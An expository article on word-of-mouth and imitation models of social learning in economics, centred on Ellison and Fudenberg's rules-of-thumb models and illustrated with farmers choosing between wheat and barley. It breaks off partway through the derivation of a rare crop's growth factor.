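# Word-of-mouth and imitation models of social learning in economics

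## The problem of learning from other people's choices and results

Word-of-mouth and imitation models in economic theory describe a population in which each person chooses between options of unknown quality, partly by looking at what a few other people picked and how it turned out for them. Economists use them mostly to study whether the whole population ends up with the same option, whether that option is the better one, and how long this takes. The literature centres on two papers by the economists Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg, *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning* (1993) and *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning* (1995).

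Social learning means using other people's choices, results or reports to make one's own choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, defines it a little more narrowly, as updating one's beliefs from what others do, what happens to them, or what they say. A person who copies a neighbour without forming any belief is a social learner under the first definition but not obviously under the second. The difference matters because much of the work on imitation is about such people.

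A farmer plants either wheat or barley each spring. One of them does better on average in her valley, but nobody knows which, and any single harvest depends on weather and luck. She can learn from her own past harvests and from her neighbours. Her options are wheat and barley; in other applications the options are products, technologies or medical practices. The market share of barley, x, is the fraction of the valley's farmers who grow it in a given year. For simplicity, all the farms have the same soil, so the crop that is better for her is better for everyone.

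### What the farmer can see

A farmer can see from the road which crops her neighbours planted, but not what they earned. She can learn from a neighbour's choice of barley only to the extent that the neighbour had a reason for it, and that reason may have been that somebody else planted barley. An information cascade can result, in which people rationally follow earlier choices regardless of their own information, so their choices reveal nothing new. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with the case where each person also sees the private information behind earlier choices. The shared evidence then keeps growing, and people eventually settle on the right action.

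A farmer who talks to her neighbours may learn both what they planted and how well it grew. This is much more useful than knowing only what they planted, though each result reflects both the quality of the crop and the neighbour's luck.

Or she may know only that most of the valley grows wheat. That popularity reflects many past decisions, but it is not obvious how much she should infer from it. Ban and Linial (2014) proved in *Market Share Indicates Quality* that the product with the larger share is more likely to be the better one under fairly weak conditions: customers do not prefer products that have worked badly for them, they do not shun products for being popular, and nothing such as price or brand distinguishes the products in advance. The more popular product can still be worse. If over half of all customers always buy whatever is leading, the leader stays in front regardless of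 its quality, and an observer cannot tell this from the market shares. Ban and Linial also point out that asking around effectively samples market share, since a farmer who questions people at random will meet mostly growers of the more common crop.

### Luck, inertia and where the valley ends up

Two kinds of luck affect a harvest. A common shock, such as a dry summer, raises or lowers a crop's payoff for everyone who grows it that year. An idiosyncratic shock, such as hail on one field or a bad sack of seed, affects only one farmer. A farmer's payoff from barley is the sum of barley's long-run average payoff, that year's common shock to barley, and her own idiosyncratic shock.

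The distinction between individual luck and shared conditions determines how much a farmer can learn by asking more people. Suppose barley yields 10 bushels an acre more than wheat in wet years, which are six out of ten, and 10 fewer in dry years. Barley is then better by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 bushels on average. Suppose also that individual luck has a standard deviation of 20 bushels, and that the farmer hears from N other people, half growing each crop. Individual luck alone then gives the difference between the two group averages a standard deviation of 40/√N. With four neighbours that is 20 bushels, twice the difference the weather produces in any one year. With 400 it is 2, and she can measure that year's difference quite accurately. In a dry year, however, she will find that wheat yielded about 10 bushels more, even though barley is better on average. Asking more neighbours would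 not correct this, because they all had the same weather, so she would need results from more years.

Most of these models also assume inertia: only a fraction α of the population reconsiders its choice in each period, and a small α means high inertia. If a fraction q of those who reconsider choose barley, next year's market share is

x(next year) = (1 − α) · x(this year) + α · q.

With α = 0.1 and barley at 30 percent, barley's share rises only to 37 percent if every farmer who reconsiders that year picks barley, and falls only to 27 percent if they all pick wheat. A single dry summer therefore cannot eliminate barley from the valley. Where farmers respond to results, market share also comes to reflect many past seasons, including ones that no individual farmer remembers, so popularity weighting (favouring the more widely used option even when it did somewhat worse last period) may be sensible.

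The models differ mainly in how people arrive at q, and economists use them to explain where x goes in the long run. Under conformity, everyone eventually uses the same option. Under diversity, both options keep a share of users that does not vanish, so in a valley of identical farms some people go on growing the worse crop indefinitely. Economists call conformity efficient social learning when everyone comes to use the option that is better on average, and inefficient herding when the option everyone ends up using can be the worse one.

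### Bayesian agents and rules of thumb

Economists model the farmer's decision in two ways. They can treat her as a Bayesian agent, who starts with prior probabilities and updates them correctly on everything she observes, including what other people's choices reveal. Or they can give her a rule of thumb, a simple, fixed decision rule that the modeller assumes rather than derives from optimal reasoning, such as "Plant whatever did better last year among the people I asked."

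Ellison and Fudenberg chose rules of thumb for three reasons. The first is that the Bayesian calculation is too hard. In *Bounded Rationality in Industrial Organization* (2006), Ellison considers a shopper who notices that an unfamiliar product is popular. To interpret this popularity, the shopper has to ask how long the product has been on the shelf, whether its buyers are repeat customers or first-time buyers, how many others those buyers consulted, and where those others got their information. In his 2022 lecture slides, *Bounded Rationality*, Ellison uses the example of a shopper who sees the person in front take a box of cereal. That choice may reflect the cereal's taste, a television commercial, or the shelf position, and the commercial and shelf position may themselves signal quality. A full Bayesian would need beliefs about everything that every cereal buyer has ever seen and eaten.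 Smallwood and Conlisk had made the same complaint in *Product Quality in Markets Where Consumers are Imperfectly Informed* (1979), asking of such a consumer, "Is it really plausible that he could solve the game?"

Their second reason is that the decision is new to the people making it. A person who faces the same problem hundreds of times may come to act as if she had done the calculation, as a good billiards player acts as if he knew mechanics. A farmer deciding whether to plant an unfamiliar crop has had no such practice, and neither have the neighbours whose behaviour she would need to interpret.

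The third, practical reason was that economists found the rational model hard to solve. This reason has held up least well. Ellison himself credits several later and contemporary papers with making the Bayesian approach tractable in some such settings, and he offers the economist Richard Schmalensee as a cautionary example. In 1978 Schmalensee defended a rule-of-thumb model of advertising by arguing that households could hardly solve the game-theoretic problem involved. Within a few years economists were routinely solving problems of that type, and much of the rule-of-thumb literature fell out of favour. But these advances did not make the problem any easier for households, so the first reason still holds.

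The usual objection to rules of thumb is that they are arbitrary, because there are endless simple rules and a modeller can pick one that gives the desired answer. Ellison's test is that the behaviour a modeller writes down should be more believable than the behaviour implicit in the rational alternative. He adds that simple models let authors work through more variants, and that authors who expect suspicion have good reason to do so. This answers the objection only in part, because it does not explain why people would keep a rule that served them badly. The case for rules of thumb therefore depends a good deal on how well they perform.

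Bayesian agents don't necessarily do better as a group, though, and Ban and Linial call the belief that they must a false intuition. Information cascades are one counterexample. Another is a lone gambler choosing between slot machines, who may neglect the best machine for a very long time or forever after some early bad luck, even if perfectly Bayesian. Similarly, farmers in a valley can reason flawlessly and still end up with the wrong crop. Ellison and Fudenberg studied whether farmers who use crude rules can end up with the right one.

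### Contagion and the S-shaped curve

Economists had models of imitation well before 1993. The simplest borrows from the study of epidemics. In the contagion model a person switches to the new option on first meeting someone who uses it. If people meet at random, the rate of new adoptions is proportional to the fraction of users, x, multiplied by the fraction of people still available to convert, 1 − x:

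dx/dt = b · x(1 − x), so that x(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀))),

where b measures how often people meet and t₀ is the date at which half of them have switched. This is the logistic curve, and it looks like a stretched S. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to meet, fastest at one half, and slow again at the end because hardly anyone remains to convert. With b = 1 per year, an option that starts with 1 percent of the population needs about 4.6 years to reach half of it.

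The best-known S-curve in economics describes the spread of hybrid seed corn among American farmers. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to adoption in states and crop-reporting districts, and summarized each area's history by when adoption began, how steep the curve was, and the ceiling where it levelled off. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, a plainer account of the work, reports that parts of Iowa had 10 percent of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. On his scale, an area with a slope of 1.00 takes four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of the acreage (the formula above gives the same figure for b = 1), and one with a slope of 0.5 takes eight. By 1959 the ceiling was close to 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt, but only about 30 to 60 percent in the dry western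 parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota.

Griliches traced the late start of hybrid corn in the South largely to seed producers, who had to breed hybrids separately for each locality and went first to the places with the largest markets. He attributed the slope of the adoption curve to profit, although its S-shape could suggest contagion. Hybrids yielded some 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere, which amounts to more extra bushels where yields are already high, and farmers in high-yield areas switched fastest. One reason he gave is that a large difference takes less time to detect than a small one when harvests are uncertain. Almost no farmer planted the whole acreage with hybrids on the first try. Farmers were running trials and looking at the results, which the pure contagion model leaves out.

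Innovations spread in a similar way in industry. In 1961 Mansfield tested a simple model of imitation on the spread of twelve innovations among firms in four industries, and found the data consistent with it. Griliches cites an earlier version of this work, which covered innovations such as diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines. He notes that the logistic curve again fitted well, and that profitability and the size of the initial investment accounted for most of the differences in speed. Metcalfe, in an essay on Mansfield's work, interprets the logistic pattern as a sign of selection among rival innovations. Because several mechanisms can produce an S-curve, the curve alone does not show that adopters copied one another.

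### Copying after a disappointment

Smallwood and Conlisk came closer to the later models because their consumers respond to quality, though only through their own experience of it. In Ellison's description, a user of product i has a "breakdown", which may be a literal failure or just a disappointment, with probability bᵢ in each period. Consumers keep their product until they have a breakdown, then choose a product with probability proportional to its market share raised to a power σ. If σ = 0, they choose each product with equal probability. If σ = 1, they copy a randomly chosen user, whether or not that user is satisfied. If σ is above 1, they favour popular products more than proportionately.

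Suppose barley disappoints a grower one year in ten and wheat one year in five. With σ = 1, a short calculation gives the change in barley's share from one year to the next:

change in x = x(1 − x)(b_wheat − b_barley) = 0.1 · x(1 − x).

The x(1 − x) term from the contagion model appears again, now multiplied by the difference in quality. Barley therefore always gains, and it goes from 5 to 95 percent of the valley in roughly sixty years, even though no farmer has compared the two crops. Wheat growers are disappointed more often and so reconsider more often, while the copying itself favours neither crop beyond its existing share. Smallwood and Conlisk proved the general result that at σ = 1 the best product takes over in the long run.

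Other values of σ give worse results. When σ is below 1, both crops survive, with barley ahead by a ratio of (b_wheat/b_barley)^(1/(1 − σ)). In the example, that ratio is two to one for purely random choice (σ = 0) and four to one for σ = 0.5, so some attention to popularity improves the outcome. Too much can ruin it, because when σ is above 1 the outcome depends on each crop's initial share. At σ = 2, barley dies out if it begins with less than a third of the valley, although it is the better crop.

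Ellison also uses the σ = 1 case to make the assumption of crude copying easier to accept. If crude copying already leads to the best product, people have little reason to replace it with something cleverer. The argument is good but limited, because it depends on the exact value of σ and on breakdowns striking users independently. The model excludes shocks that affect everyone at once, such as a dry summer that disappoints every barley grower.

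### Kirman's ants

Kirman (1993), in *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment*, started from the puzzle that when ants are offered two identical food sources, most crowd onto one, and after a while the crowd moves to the other. Kirman notes that people choosing between restaurants have shown the same pattern.

In his model, which *Schrödinger's ants* (2020) restates, an ant changes source either spontaneously or after meeting an ant from the other source that wins it over. An ant switches spontaneously at rate ε, and each ant at the other source wins it over at rate μ. If ε is greater than μ, the colony spends most of its time near an even split. If ε is smaller than μ, the even split becomes the least likely state and, as *Exact time-dependent dynamics of discrete binary choice models* (2022) also derives, the most likely states are those with every ant at a single source. Even when ε equals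 μ, recruitment causes about fifty times as many moves as spontaneous switching in an evenly divided colony of 100 ants, because each ant has 50 potential recruiters.

At almost any moment, most of the ants in Kirman's model crowd at one of two identical food sources, but the favoured source keeps changing. Because the sources are identical, a crowd at one is not evidence that it is better. Kirman proposed the same mechanism for herding in financial markets.

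Kirman's ants and the people in the contagion model adopt whatever they happen to meet. Smallwood and Conlisk's consumers react to their own disappointments, but they too copy others without asking how those others fared. None of these models includes someone who compares another person's results with her own, such as a farmer who asks a neighbor what his barley brought in last year and compares the answer with her own wheat.

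## Choosing the technology that did better last season: Ellison and Fudenberg's 1993 model

In *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning*, Ellison and Fudenberg (1993) model farmers who compare how two technologies did last season, ignore every earlier season, and choose by a fixed rule. In one setting, the same technology is best for everybody, and they ask whether all the farmers find it. In the other, the farmers live along a line and each technology suits some of them, so they ask how many end up with the wrong one.

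### One valley with one best crop

Let barley's lead over wheat in any one season be θ + ε, where θ is its average lead and ε is a common shock that averages zero. Each year a fraction α of the farmers reconsiders which crop to plant, and each of them sees the average harvest of both crops across the whole valley. Individual luck cancels out in averages that large, so these farmers have excellent information about how the crops compared in that season's weather, but none about other seasons.

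In the simplest version, a farmer who reconsiders plants whichever crop did better. Since they all see the same two averages, they all pick the same crop, and barley's share can move in only two ways:

- x(next year) = (1 − α)x + α, if barley did better, which happens with probability p;
- x(next year) = (1 − α)x, if wheat did better, which happens with probability 1 − p.

Averaging the two gives (1 − α)x + αp, so the expected share closes a fraction α of its distance to p each year. The actual share never settles at p, because every season pushes it up or down. Its long-run variance V has to satisfy V = (1 − α)²V + α²p(1 − p), where the first term is what remains of the old variation and the second is what the new season adds. Solving for V gives

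V = p(1 − p) · α/(2 − α).

In the valley of the earlier example, barley does better in wet years, which are six out of ten, so p = 0.6. With α = 0.1, barley's share averages 60 percent, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If every farmer reconsidered every year, the whole valley would switch crops whenever the weather changed. Inertia makes these swings smaller but leaves the average at 60 percent. If farmers chose by tossing coins, barley's share would average 50 percent, so perfect knowledge of last season's averages raises it by only ten percentage points.

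### Giving weight to popularity

Ellison and Fudenberg then add popularity weighting. A farmer who reconsiders now plants barley if its lead last season was at least

m(1 − 2x).

When the valley is evenly split, this is zero and she compares only the harvests. With m = 1 and barley at 30 percent, she will plant barley only if it did better by at least 0.4. At 70 percent, she will plant it even if it did worse by 0.4.

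To see what m does, suppose ε is equally likely to fall anywhere between −σ and σ, with θ positive but smaller than σ. (Here σ measures how much the weather matters, and has no connection with the exponent in Smallwood and Conlisk's model.) The probability that this year's revisers choose barley is then

q(x) = [σ + θ − m(1 − 2x)] / 2σ,

or 0 or 1 where the formula would go outside those limits. Most of the result follows from looking at the two ends. If everyone grows barley, the worst possible season gives it a lead of θ − σ, and farmers stay with it anyway when m is at least σ − θ. If nobody grows barley, its best possible lead is θ + σ, and no season can persuade anyone to try it when m is at least that large.

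With too little weight on popularity (m below σ − θ), neither crop ever takes over the valley for good. Barley's share keeps fluctuating around an average of 1/2 + θ/(2(σ − m)), which rises with m. With m = σ, everyone ends up growing the better crop from any starting point. With too much weight (m above σ + θ), everyone always ends up growing the same crop, but it may be the worse one. The following example uses σ = 1 and θ = 0.2, so barley again does better in six seasons out of ten.

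| Popularity weight m | Chance that revisers pick barley when nobody grows it | The same chance when everyone grows it | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | Share fluctuates around 60% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 85% | Share fluctuates around 70% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | Everyone grows barley |
| 1.5 | 0% | 100% | Everyone grows the same crop, which may be wheat |

At m = 1.5, barley is sure to die out if it starts below 10 percent of the valley and sure to take over if it starts above about 77 percent. In between, the outcome depends on the weather. The expected change in barley's share is negative below 30 percent and positive above it, so a new crop that starts with few growers is unlikely to spread, however good it is.

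Setting m = σ works for any value of θ, so a farmer doesn't need to know how much better the better crop is, or which one it is. She does need to know roughly how much the weather matters. In the example, any weight between 0.8 and 1.2 leads the valley to grow barley. This range is 2θ wide, so it is narrow when the crops are nearly equal, which is also when growing the wrong one does the least harm.

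The model does not explain why each farmer would use the weight that suits the valley, because Ellison and Fudenberg assume the rule, including the weight. The complaint that a modeller can pick whatever rule gives a nice result therefore applies in particular to the choice of m = σ.

The clean division into three cases also depends on a limit to how bad a season can be. If shocks followed a normal distribution, a season bad enough to outweigh barley's popularity would eventually come, whatever weight farmers gave to popularity, and some would switch to wheat even if everyone in the valley grew barley. With enough weight on popularity, such seasons would be rare, and only a fraction α of the farmers would switch in each.

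### Why market share can stand in for memory

Popularity weighting helps because market share reflects old harvests, and the simplest version of the model shows exactly how. Take the valley with m = 0, and write y₁ = 1 if barley won last season and 0 if it lost, y₂ for the season before, and so on. Applying the rule for x over and over gives

x = α[y₁ + (1 − α)y₂ + (1 − α)²y₃ + …].

So barley's share is a running count of the seasons it won that gives more weight to recent seasons. With α = 0.1, a season's weight halves about every six and a half years. A harvest from ten years ago still affects the share, even though no farmer remembers it, because some farmers are still growing the crop they chose in response to it.

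The majority's choice is a much better guide than last year's result. In the example, barley's share averages 60 percent and varies by about 11 points, so barley has the majority roughly four years in five. A lone farmer who always planted the majority crop would be right about 80 percent of the time, against 60 percent for her neighbours who compare last season's harvests.

But she would be free-riding on them. If everyone did the same, the share would stop responding to harvests, as it does with Ban and Linial's customers who always buy the leader. This happens as m becomes very large. Popularity is informative only while enough people still react to payoffs, and overweighting popularity is harmful because it stops them from doing so.

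Antić and Pei (2026), in *Informative Imitation*, give a Bayesian model in which more copying can make a crowd more informative. Each person sees how many of the last few people took a risky action. Only some people know whether the action is profitable. People with low costs take it regardless, while those with high costs want to take it only if it is profitable. When uninformed people are more willing to join a run of risky choices, runs last longer, and a longer run contains more choices by people who knew. Suppose half of the people are informed and half have high costs. If uninformed high-cost people never copy, a run of two risky choices is 2.25 times as likely when the action is profitable as when it isn't. If they always copy such runs, it is 2.5 times as likely.

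The two results are compatible. Antić and Pei's informed people keep acting on what they know whatever the crowd does, so copying never cuts off the supply of information. In the valley, the same farmers must both copy and react to harvests, and when m is large none of them reacts to harvests. Even in Antić and Pei's model, the effect can reverse if uninformed people can learn that the risky action exists only by seeing someone take it.

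*When Good News Fails in Evolution* (Wu, 2026) offers a closer parallel to overweighting. In its model, popularity affects which options people come across, and they adopt an option after getting good news about it. If the chance of coming across an option is proportional to its market share raised to a power above 1, any option that everybody uses is stable, even if it is worse than the alternatives. Better options produce more good news per trial, but hardly anyone tries them while they are rare.

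In Wu's model any power above 1 protects a bad option, whereas in Ellison and Fudenberg's model m can exceed σ by up to θ without harm. The difference arises because Ellison and Fudenberg assume that everyone sees barley's average harvest even when almost nobody grows it, so every farmer who reconsiders will learn of a good enough season. This assumption is generous for a new technology, and they dropped it in their 1995 model, where each person hears from only a few others.

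### How long the better technology takes

Eventually adopting the right crop may be of little benefit to farmers if it takes several generations. Popularity weighting slows the adoption of a better new technology, because few people use it at first.

With m = σ = 1 and θ = 0.2, a crop that nobody grows needs a lead of 1 before anyone will plant it, and it gets one in only one season out of ten. From then on its share rises by αθ/2σ a year on average. With α = 0.1 that is one percentage point, so barley, the better crop, takes about ninety years to reach the 90 percent at which its position becomes safe. If θ were 0.02, it would take nearly a thousand years. At m = 0, where farmers give no weight to popularity, barley's expected share covers half the distance to 60 percent in under seven years, but farmers never all settle on it.

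The speed depends on θ/σ, the size of the advantage relative to the noise. This agrees with Griliches's finding that farmers switched to hybrid corn fastest where they had the most to gain.

If θ were 0.8 and everything else stayed the same, barley would be safe after about fifteen years instead of ninety. The same rule can therefore work within a couple of decades or take too long to be of practical use, and Ellison and Fudenberg warn that a better technology can be slow to catch on when it is new.

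Farmers might do better by watching the trend in barley's share as well as its level. If barley has a 5 percent share, it may have done worse than wheat for fifty years, or it may be a good crop that arrived the year before last. Farmers can often tell which by whether the share is rising or falling.

### A bias towards whatever usually wins

The rule has another weakness. When farmers consider only which crop did better, barley's share depends on how often barley does better and hardly at all on the size of its advantage. Ellison and Fudenberg point out that this biases the rule against technologies with a higher mean payoff but a lower median.

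Suppose, for example, that drought-resistant seed yields 5 bushels an acre less than ordinary seed in three years out of four, and 30 more in the fourth, when the rains fail. Its average advantage is 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 bushels, almost twice barley's advantage over wheat in the earlier example. But it does better in only one year in four, so with m = 0 it covers a quarter of the valley on average. By the same logic, farmers will favor a crop that does slightly better in most years and fails disastrously once in a while.

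Popularity weighting helps little here, because market share can substitute for a forgotten record of which seed did better each season, but not for a record of how much better it did. With m = 10, the resistant seed would be safe once it reached 75 percent of the valley, since farmers would then keep planting it despite a 5-bushel loss. Until then, its share moves exactly as it would without weighting. With α = 0.1, that share fluctuates around 25 percent with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so reaching 75 percent would require a rise of five standard deviations above the average.

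### Different people along a line

So far one crop has been best for everyone. In their second setting, Ellison and Fudenberg place people along a line on which conditions change gradually, so that a different technology is better at each end. Each person sees only the neighbours inside her observation window, which extends a distance w on either side of her. She compares the average payoffs of the neighbours using each technology and picks the one with the higher average, without correcting for differences between their land and hers.

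Suppose farms lie along a long road running from west to east, and let s be a farm's distance in miles east of the point where the two crops do equally well. Leaving shocks aside, the payoff is βs from wheat and (β + 1)s from barley, measured from a common baseline. Barley's true advantage is the difference, s, so farms east of zero should grow barley and farms west of it should grow wheat. The number β measures how quickly the land improves for wheat toward the east.

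Now suppose everyone east of some boundary c grows barley and everyone west of it grows wheat. The farmer at the boundary sees barley growers who are on average w/2 miles to her east, and wheat growers who are on average w/2 miles to her west. The boundary stops moving when the two groups look equally successful to her:

(β + 1)(c + w/2) = β(c − w/2), which gives c = −(2β + 1)w/2.

With β = 1 and a window of two miles, the boundary settles three miles west of where it should be. The barley and wheat growers whom a farmer at the boundary can see both earn −4 on average, so he has no reason to change. But everyone in those three miles would earn more from wheat. Barley looks better than it is because the people who grow it have better land. The errors cancel only at β = −1/2, when the two crops respond to location in equal and opposite ways.

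The size of the mistake is proportional to w, so people who look only at close neighbours make better choices in the end. But a narrow window also slows the spread of a crop. If barley starts twenty miles east of zero, it can advance by at most w miles a season, since no farmer beyond that distance sees anyone growing it. It needs at least ten seasons to reach zero, where it should stop, with a two-mile window, and at least twenty with a one-mile window. Doubling the window doubles the top speed, but it also doubles the length of road with the wrong crop. The total loss goes up fourfold, because barley suits the additional farms least.

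Popularity weighting makes the boundary move less after a single unusual season. It does not change where the boundary settles, because the farmer at the boundary sees equal numbers growing each crop.

Ellison and Fudenberg give an example in which a worse technology spreads everywhere. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the land improves by one bushel per mile toward the east for both crops, and barley yields one bushel less than wheat on every farm. If barley starts at the eastern end, any farmer who can see both crops sees barley growers who live, on average, w miles east of the wheat growers. With a two-mile window, the barley growers' land is worth two bushels more, so barley appears to be one bushel better than wheat. Every such farmer chooses barley, and the boundary moves west until no wheat is left. With a half-mile window, the difference in land is worth only half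 a bushel, so barley looks worse and these farmers choose wheat, which moves the boundary back east.

In this example, the farmers mistakenly attribute the effect of the land to the crop. Gathering more data of the same kind would not help, and looking at more distant fields makes things worse. A farmer could avoid the mistake by comparing each neighbour's harvest with what the same field used to produce, but the rule leaves out past harvests.

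Hedlund and Oyarzun (2016), in *Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, studied a mixed population of two types of people, each with its own best action. Each person compares her payoff with that of one randomly chosen other person. She also gets a noisy but unbiased signal of how much better or worse she would do than the person she is watching. This signal lets her make roughly the correction that the farmers along the road fail to make, so anyone who sees both actions is more likely than not to choose the right one for herself.

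The outcome is still inefficient. Either everyone converges on the action that suits one type, or both types end up divided between the two actions. Everyone converges when one type is much larger than the other or has much more at stake, since its favourite action then becomes so common that the other type keeps observing it. Hedlund and Oyarzun note that this convergence cannot happen in Ellison and Fudenberg's main spatial model, where people mostly see neighbours with the same best choice as themselves. They also find that a type does better when its members mostly observe one another, which is similar to the result about narrow windows.

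### Forgotten seasons and missing neighbours

Ellison and Fudenberg's most serious doubt about these rules is that people ignore so much history. In the valley with σ = 1 and θ = 0.2, last season's winner is the better crop 60 percent of the time. A farmer who kept a notebook for ten years and chose the crop with the higher average would be right about 86 percent of the time, and after 25 years about 96 percent. This takes no difficult Bayesian calculation, so the difficulty of full rationality does not explain why people would forget everything before last year.

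In *Social Learning in Social Networks*, Lamberson recounts Ellison and Fudenberg's argument that limited memory makes sense when people rarely revise their decisions. Someone who reconsiders once in ten years may well not have followed the results in between. This is plausible for a household buying a car, but less so for a farmer who watches the neighbouring fields every summer.

Lamberson's own model gives some idea of what longer memory would change. People in it start with beliefs about a new technology and update them on the payoffs that their neighbours in a social network received in the last period. With memory this short, some people use the technology and others do not at every stable outcome. As memory grows without limit, everyone chooses the better option. But slightly longer memory can reduce the use of a good technology when people start out very optimistic about it, because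 their initial optimism was a better guide than a few noisy results.

Ellison and Fudenberg also worried that successful people may move away. Everyone in the spatial model stays put, so a farmer sees all her neighbours' results, good and bad. If the farmers who did well with barley left for better land or the city, most of the barley growers she could still see would be those who had done badly, and a good crop could look like a poor one. A wider window would not necessarily correct this, since successful growers could be leaving all along the road.

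## How word of mouth moves market shares: Ellison and Fudenberg's 1995 model

In the 1993 model, every farmer could see the average harvest of both crops across the whole valley. In Ellison and Fudenberg's *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning* (1995), each farmer instead hears from only a few other people, whose results partly reflect their individual luck. The main result is that the number of people she asks determines whether the valley ends up with one crop or keeps two, and asking fewer people makes a single crop more likely.

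The mechanism is easiest to follow when the two crops are equally good, because then neither choice is wrong and the only question is whether both crops remain in use.

### What a farmer hears and what she does with it

The population is a continuum of farmers, so each one is a negligible part of the whole. If a farmer has a 30 percent chance of switching, exactly 30 percent of the farmers in her position switch. A crop's average payoff is the same for every farmer.

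Each season, a common shock puts barley ahead of wheat by θ on every farm with probability p, and behind by θ with probability 1 − p. Barley's average lead is therefore (2p − 1)θ, and the crops are equally good on average when p = 1/2. Each farmer's harvest also includes an idiosyncratic shock, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. (In the 1993 model, θ stood for the average lead and σ for the range of the weather.) The results below depend on the ratio η = θ/σ, which measures the size of the common shock relative to the spread of the idiosyncratic shocks.

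Each season, a fraction α of the farmers reconsider what to plant. Each of them asks N others, chosen at random from the whole valley, what they are growing and how it did. She adds her own harvest to the list, works out the average for each crop, and plants the one with the higher average. If all N + 1 harvests on her list come from the same crop, she has nothing to compare it with, so she plants that crop again, even if it did badly.

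A farmer can switch only to a crop that someone in her sample grows (the must-see rule). Unlike in the 1993 model, a crop that has vanished cannot return, and farmers with small samples usually don't hear about a rare crop. If 5 percent of the valley grows barley, a wheat grower who asks four people has about a 19 percent chance of hearing about barley. If she asks forty, the chance is 87 percent. Wu describes this as an implicit popularity bias in the sampling.

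Popularity has no other influence on the farmer's decision. If she hears of one barley harvest and four wheat harvests, she compares the barley yield with the average of the four wheat yields and gives no weight to having heard of more wheat harvests.

### Asking one neighbour

With N = 1, the farmers who reconsider fall into four groups. Let x be barley's market share and q the probability that one barley harvest beats one wheat harvest this season.

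- A fraction x² grow barley and ask a barley grower. All of them stay with barley.
- A fraction x(1 − x) grow barley and ask a wheat grower. A fraction q of these stay with barley.
- A fraction (1 − x)x grow wheat and ask a barley grower. A fraction q of these switch to barley.
- A fraction (1 − x)² grow wheat and ask a wheat grower. None of them plants barley.

The gap between two harvests contains two idiosyncratic shocks, so its standard deviation is σ√2. That gives q = Φ(η/√2) in a season that favours barley and q = Φ(−η/√2) in one that favours wheat, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Adding up the groups,

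x(next year) = (1 − α)x + α[x² + 2x(1 − x)q],

which simplifies to

x(next year) = x + α · x(1 − x)(2q − 1).

The factor x(1 − x) from the contagion model appears again, here because only farmers who meet someone growing the other crop have a decision to make. The last factor is positive in barley's good seasons and negative in its bad ones. Suppose the weather makes one crop yield 10 bushels more than the other, and individual luck has a standard deviation of 5 bushels, so that η = 2. Then q is 0.92 in a good season for barley and 0.08 in a bad one. With α = 0.1, a barley share of 30 percent becomes 31.8 percent after a good season and 28.2 percent after a bad one.

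Exactly how individual luck enters the model makes little difference. Celis, Krafft and Vishnoi (2017) point out in *A Distributed Learning Dynamics in Social Groups* that the two people's shocks combine into a single symmetric random term, so the crop that the season favoured always does better in more than half of the comparisons.

When the crops are equally good, the upward and downward steps are the same size and equally likely, so barley's expected share next year equals its share this year. If one crop eventually takes over, the chance that it is barley therefore equals barley's starting share. When N = 1, one crop does eventually take over, because of how gains and losses compound.

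### The general equation

With larger samples it is simpler to count the whole list of N + 1 harvests, including the farmer's own. A farmer picked at random grows barley with probability x, and so does each person she asks, so the number of barley harvests on her list, k, has a binomial distribution with N + 1 draws. The average of k barley harvests minus the average of N + 1 − k wheat harvests has a standard deviation of σ√(1/k + 1/(N + 1 − k)). Barley therefore wins the comparison with probability

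q(k) = Φ( ±η / √(1/k + 1/(N + 1 − k)) ),

with a plus sign in barley's good seasons and a minus sign in its bad ones. Next year's share is

x(next year) = (1 − α)x + α[ x^(N+1) + Σ C(N+1, k) · x^k · (1 − x)^(N+1−k) · q(k) ],

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N and C(N+1, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N + 1 harvests are barley. The two exponents have to add up to N + 1, since everyone on the list grows one crop or the other. Setting N = 1 leaves a single term, k = 1, and gives back the equation above.

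Only two things in this equation change from year to year, the share and the sign of the common shock. Individual luck leads some farmers to misjudge the season, but with a continuum of farmers, the fraction who do so is predictable.

When N is very large and both crops are common, nearly every farmer who reconsiders correctly identifies the season's winner. The model then behaves like the simplest version of the 1993 model, with barley's share moving around p. The two models differ when one crop is so rare that most farmers hear little or nothing about it, and what happens then determines whether that crop can disappear.

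### Why average growth is misleading

Suppose a rare crop's share falls by 50 percent in half of all seasons and rises by 50 percent in the other half. Its average growth is zero, but the share still shrinks over time, because a bad season and a good one, in either order, multiply it by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. After ten of each, the share is about 6 percent of its starting value.

The expected share stays constant because a few lucky histories, with long runs of good seasons, produce very large shares that balance all the histories in which the crop has nearly disappeared. A valley has only one history, and the chance that it is one of the lucky ones shrinks towards zero as the years pass.

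The right average to use is that of log γ, where γ is the factor by which the share is multiplied in a season. After many seasons the share is a long product of these factors, so its logarithm is a sum. By the law of large numbers, that sum grows or shrinks at a rate given by the average of log γ. In the example the average is ½ log 0.5 + ½ log 1.5 = ½ log 0.75, or about −0.14 a season, so the crop dies out. If bad seasons halve its share, the crop survives only if the equally likely good seasons more than double it.

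Ellison and Fudenberg's Lemma 1 applies this reasoning to shares near zero. Suppose that when x is small, next season's share is approximately γx, where γ takes one of two values at random each season. If the average of log γ is positive, x converges to zero with probability zero. If the average is negative, x converges to zero with positive probability once it is close enough, but not with certainty, because a run of high γ values can still lift the share out of the region where the approximation holds. The same test applied to wheat's share shows whether wheat can die out when nearly everybody grows barley.

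### The growth factor of a rare crop

To use the lemma we need γ. Suppose barley is so rare that hardly any list contains more than one barley harvest. That one harvest competes with the average of N wheat harvests, and it wins with probability

q = Φ( ±η / √(1 + 1/N) ).

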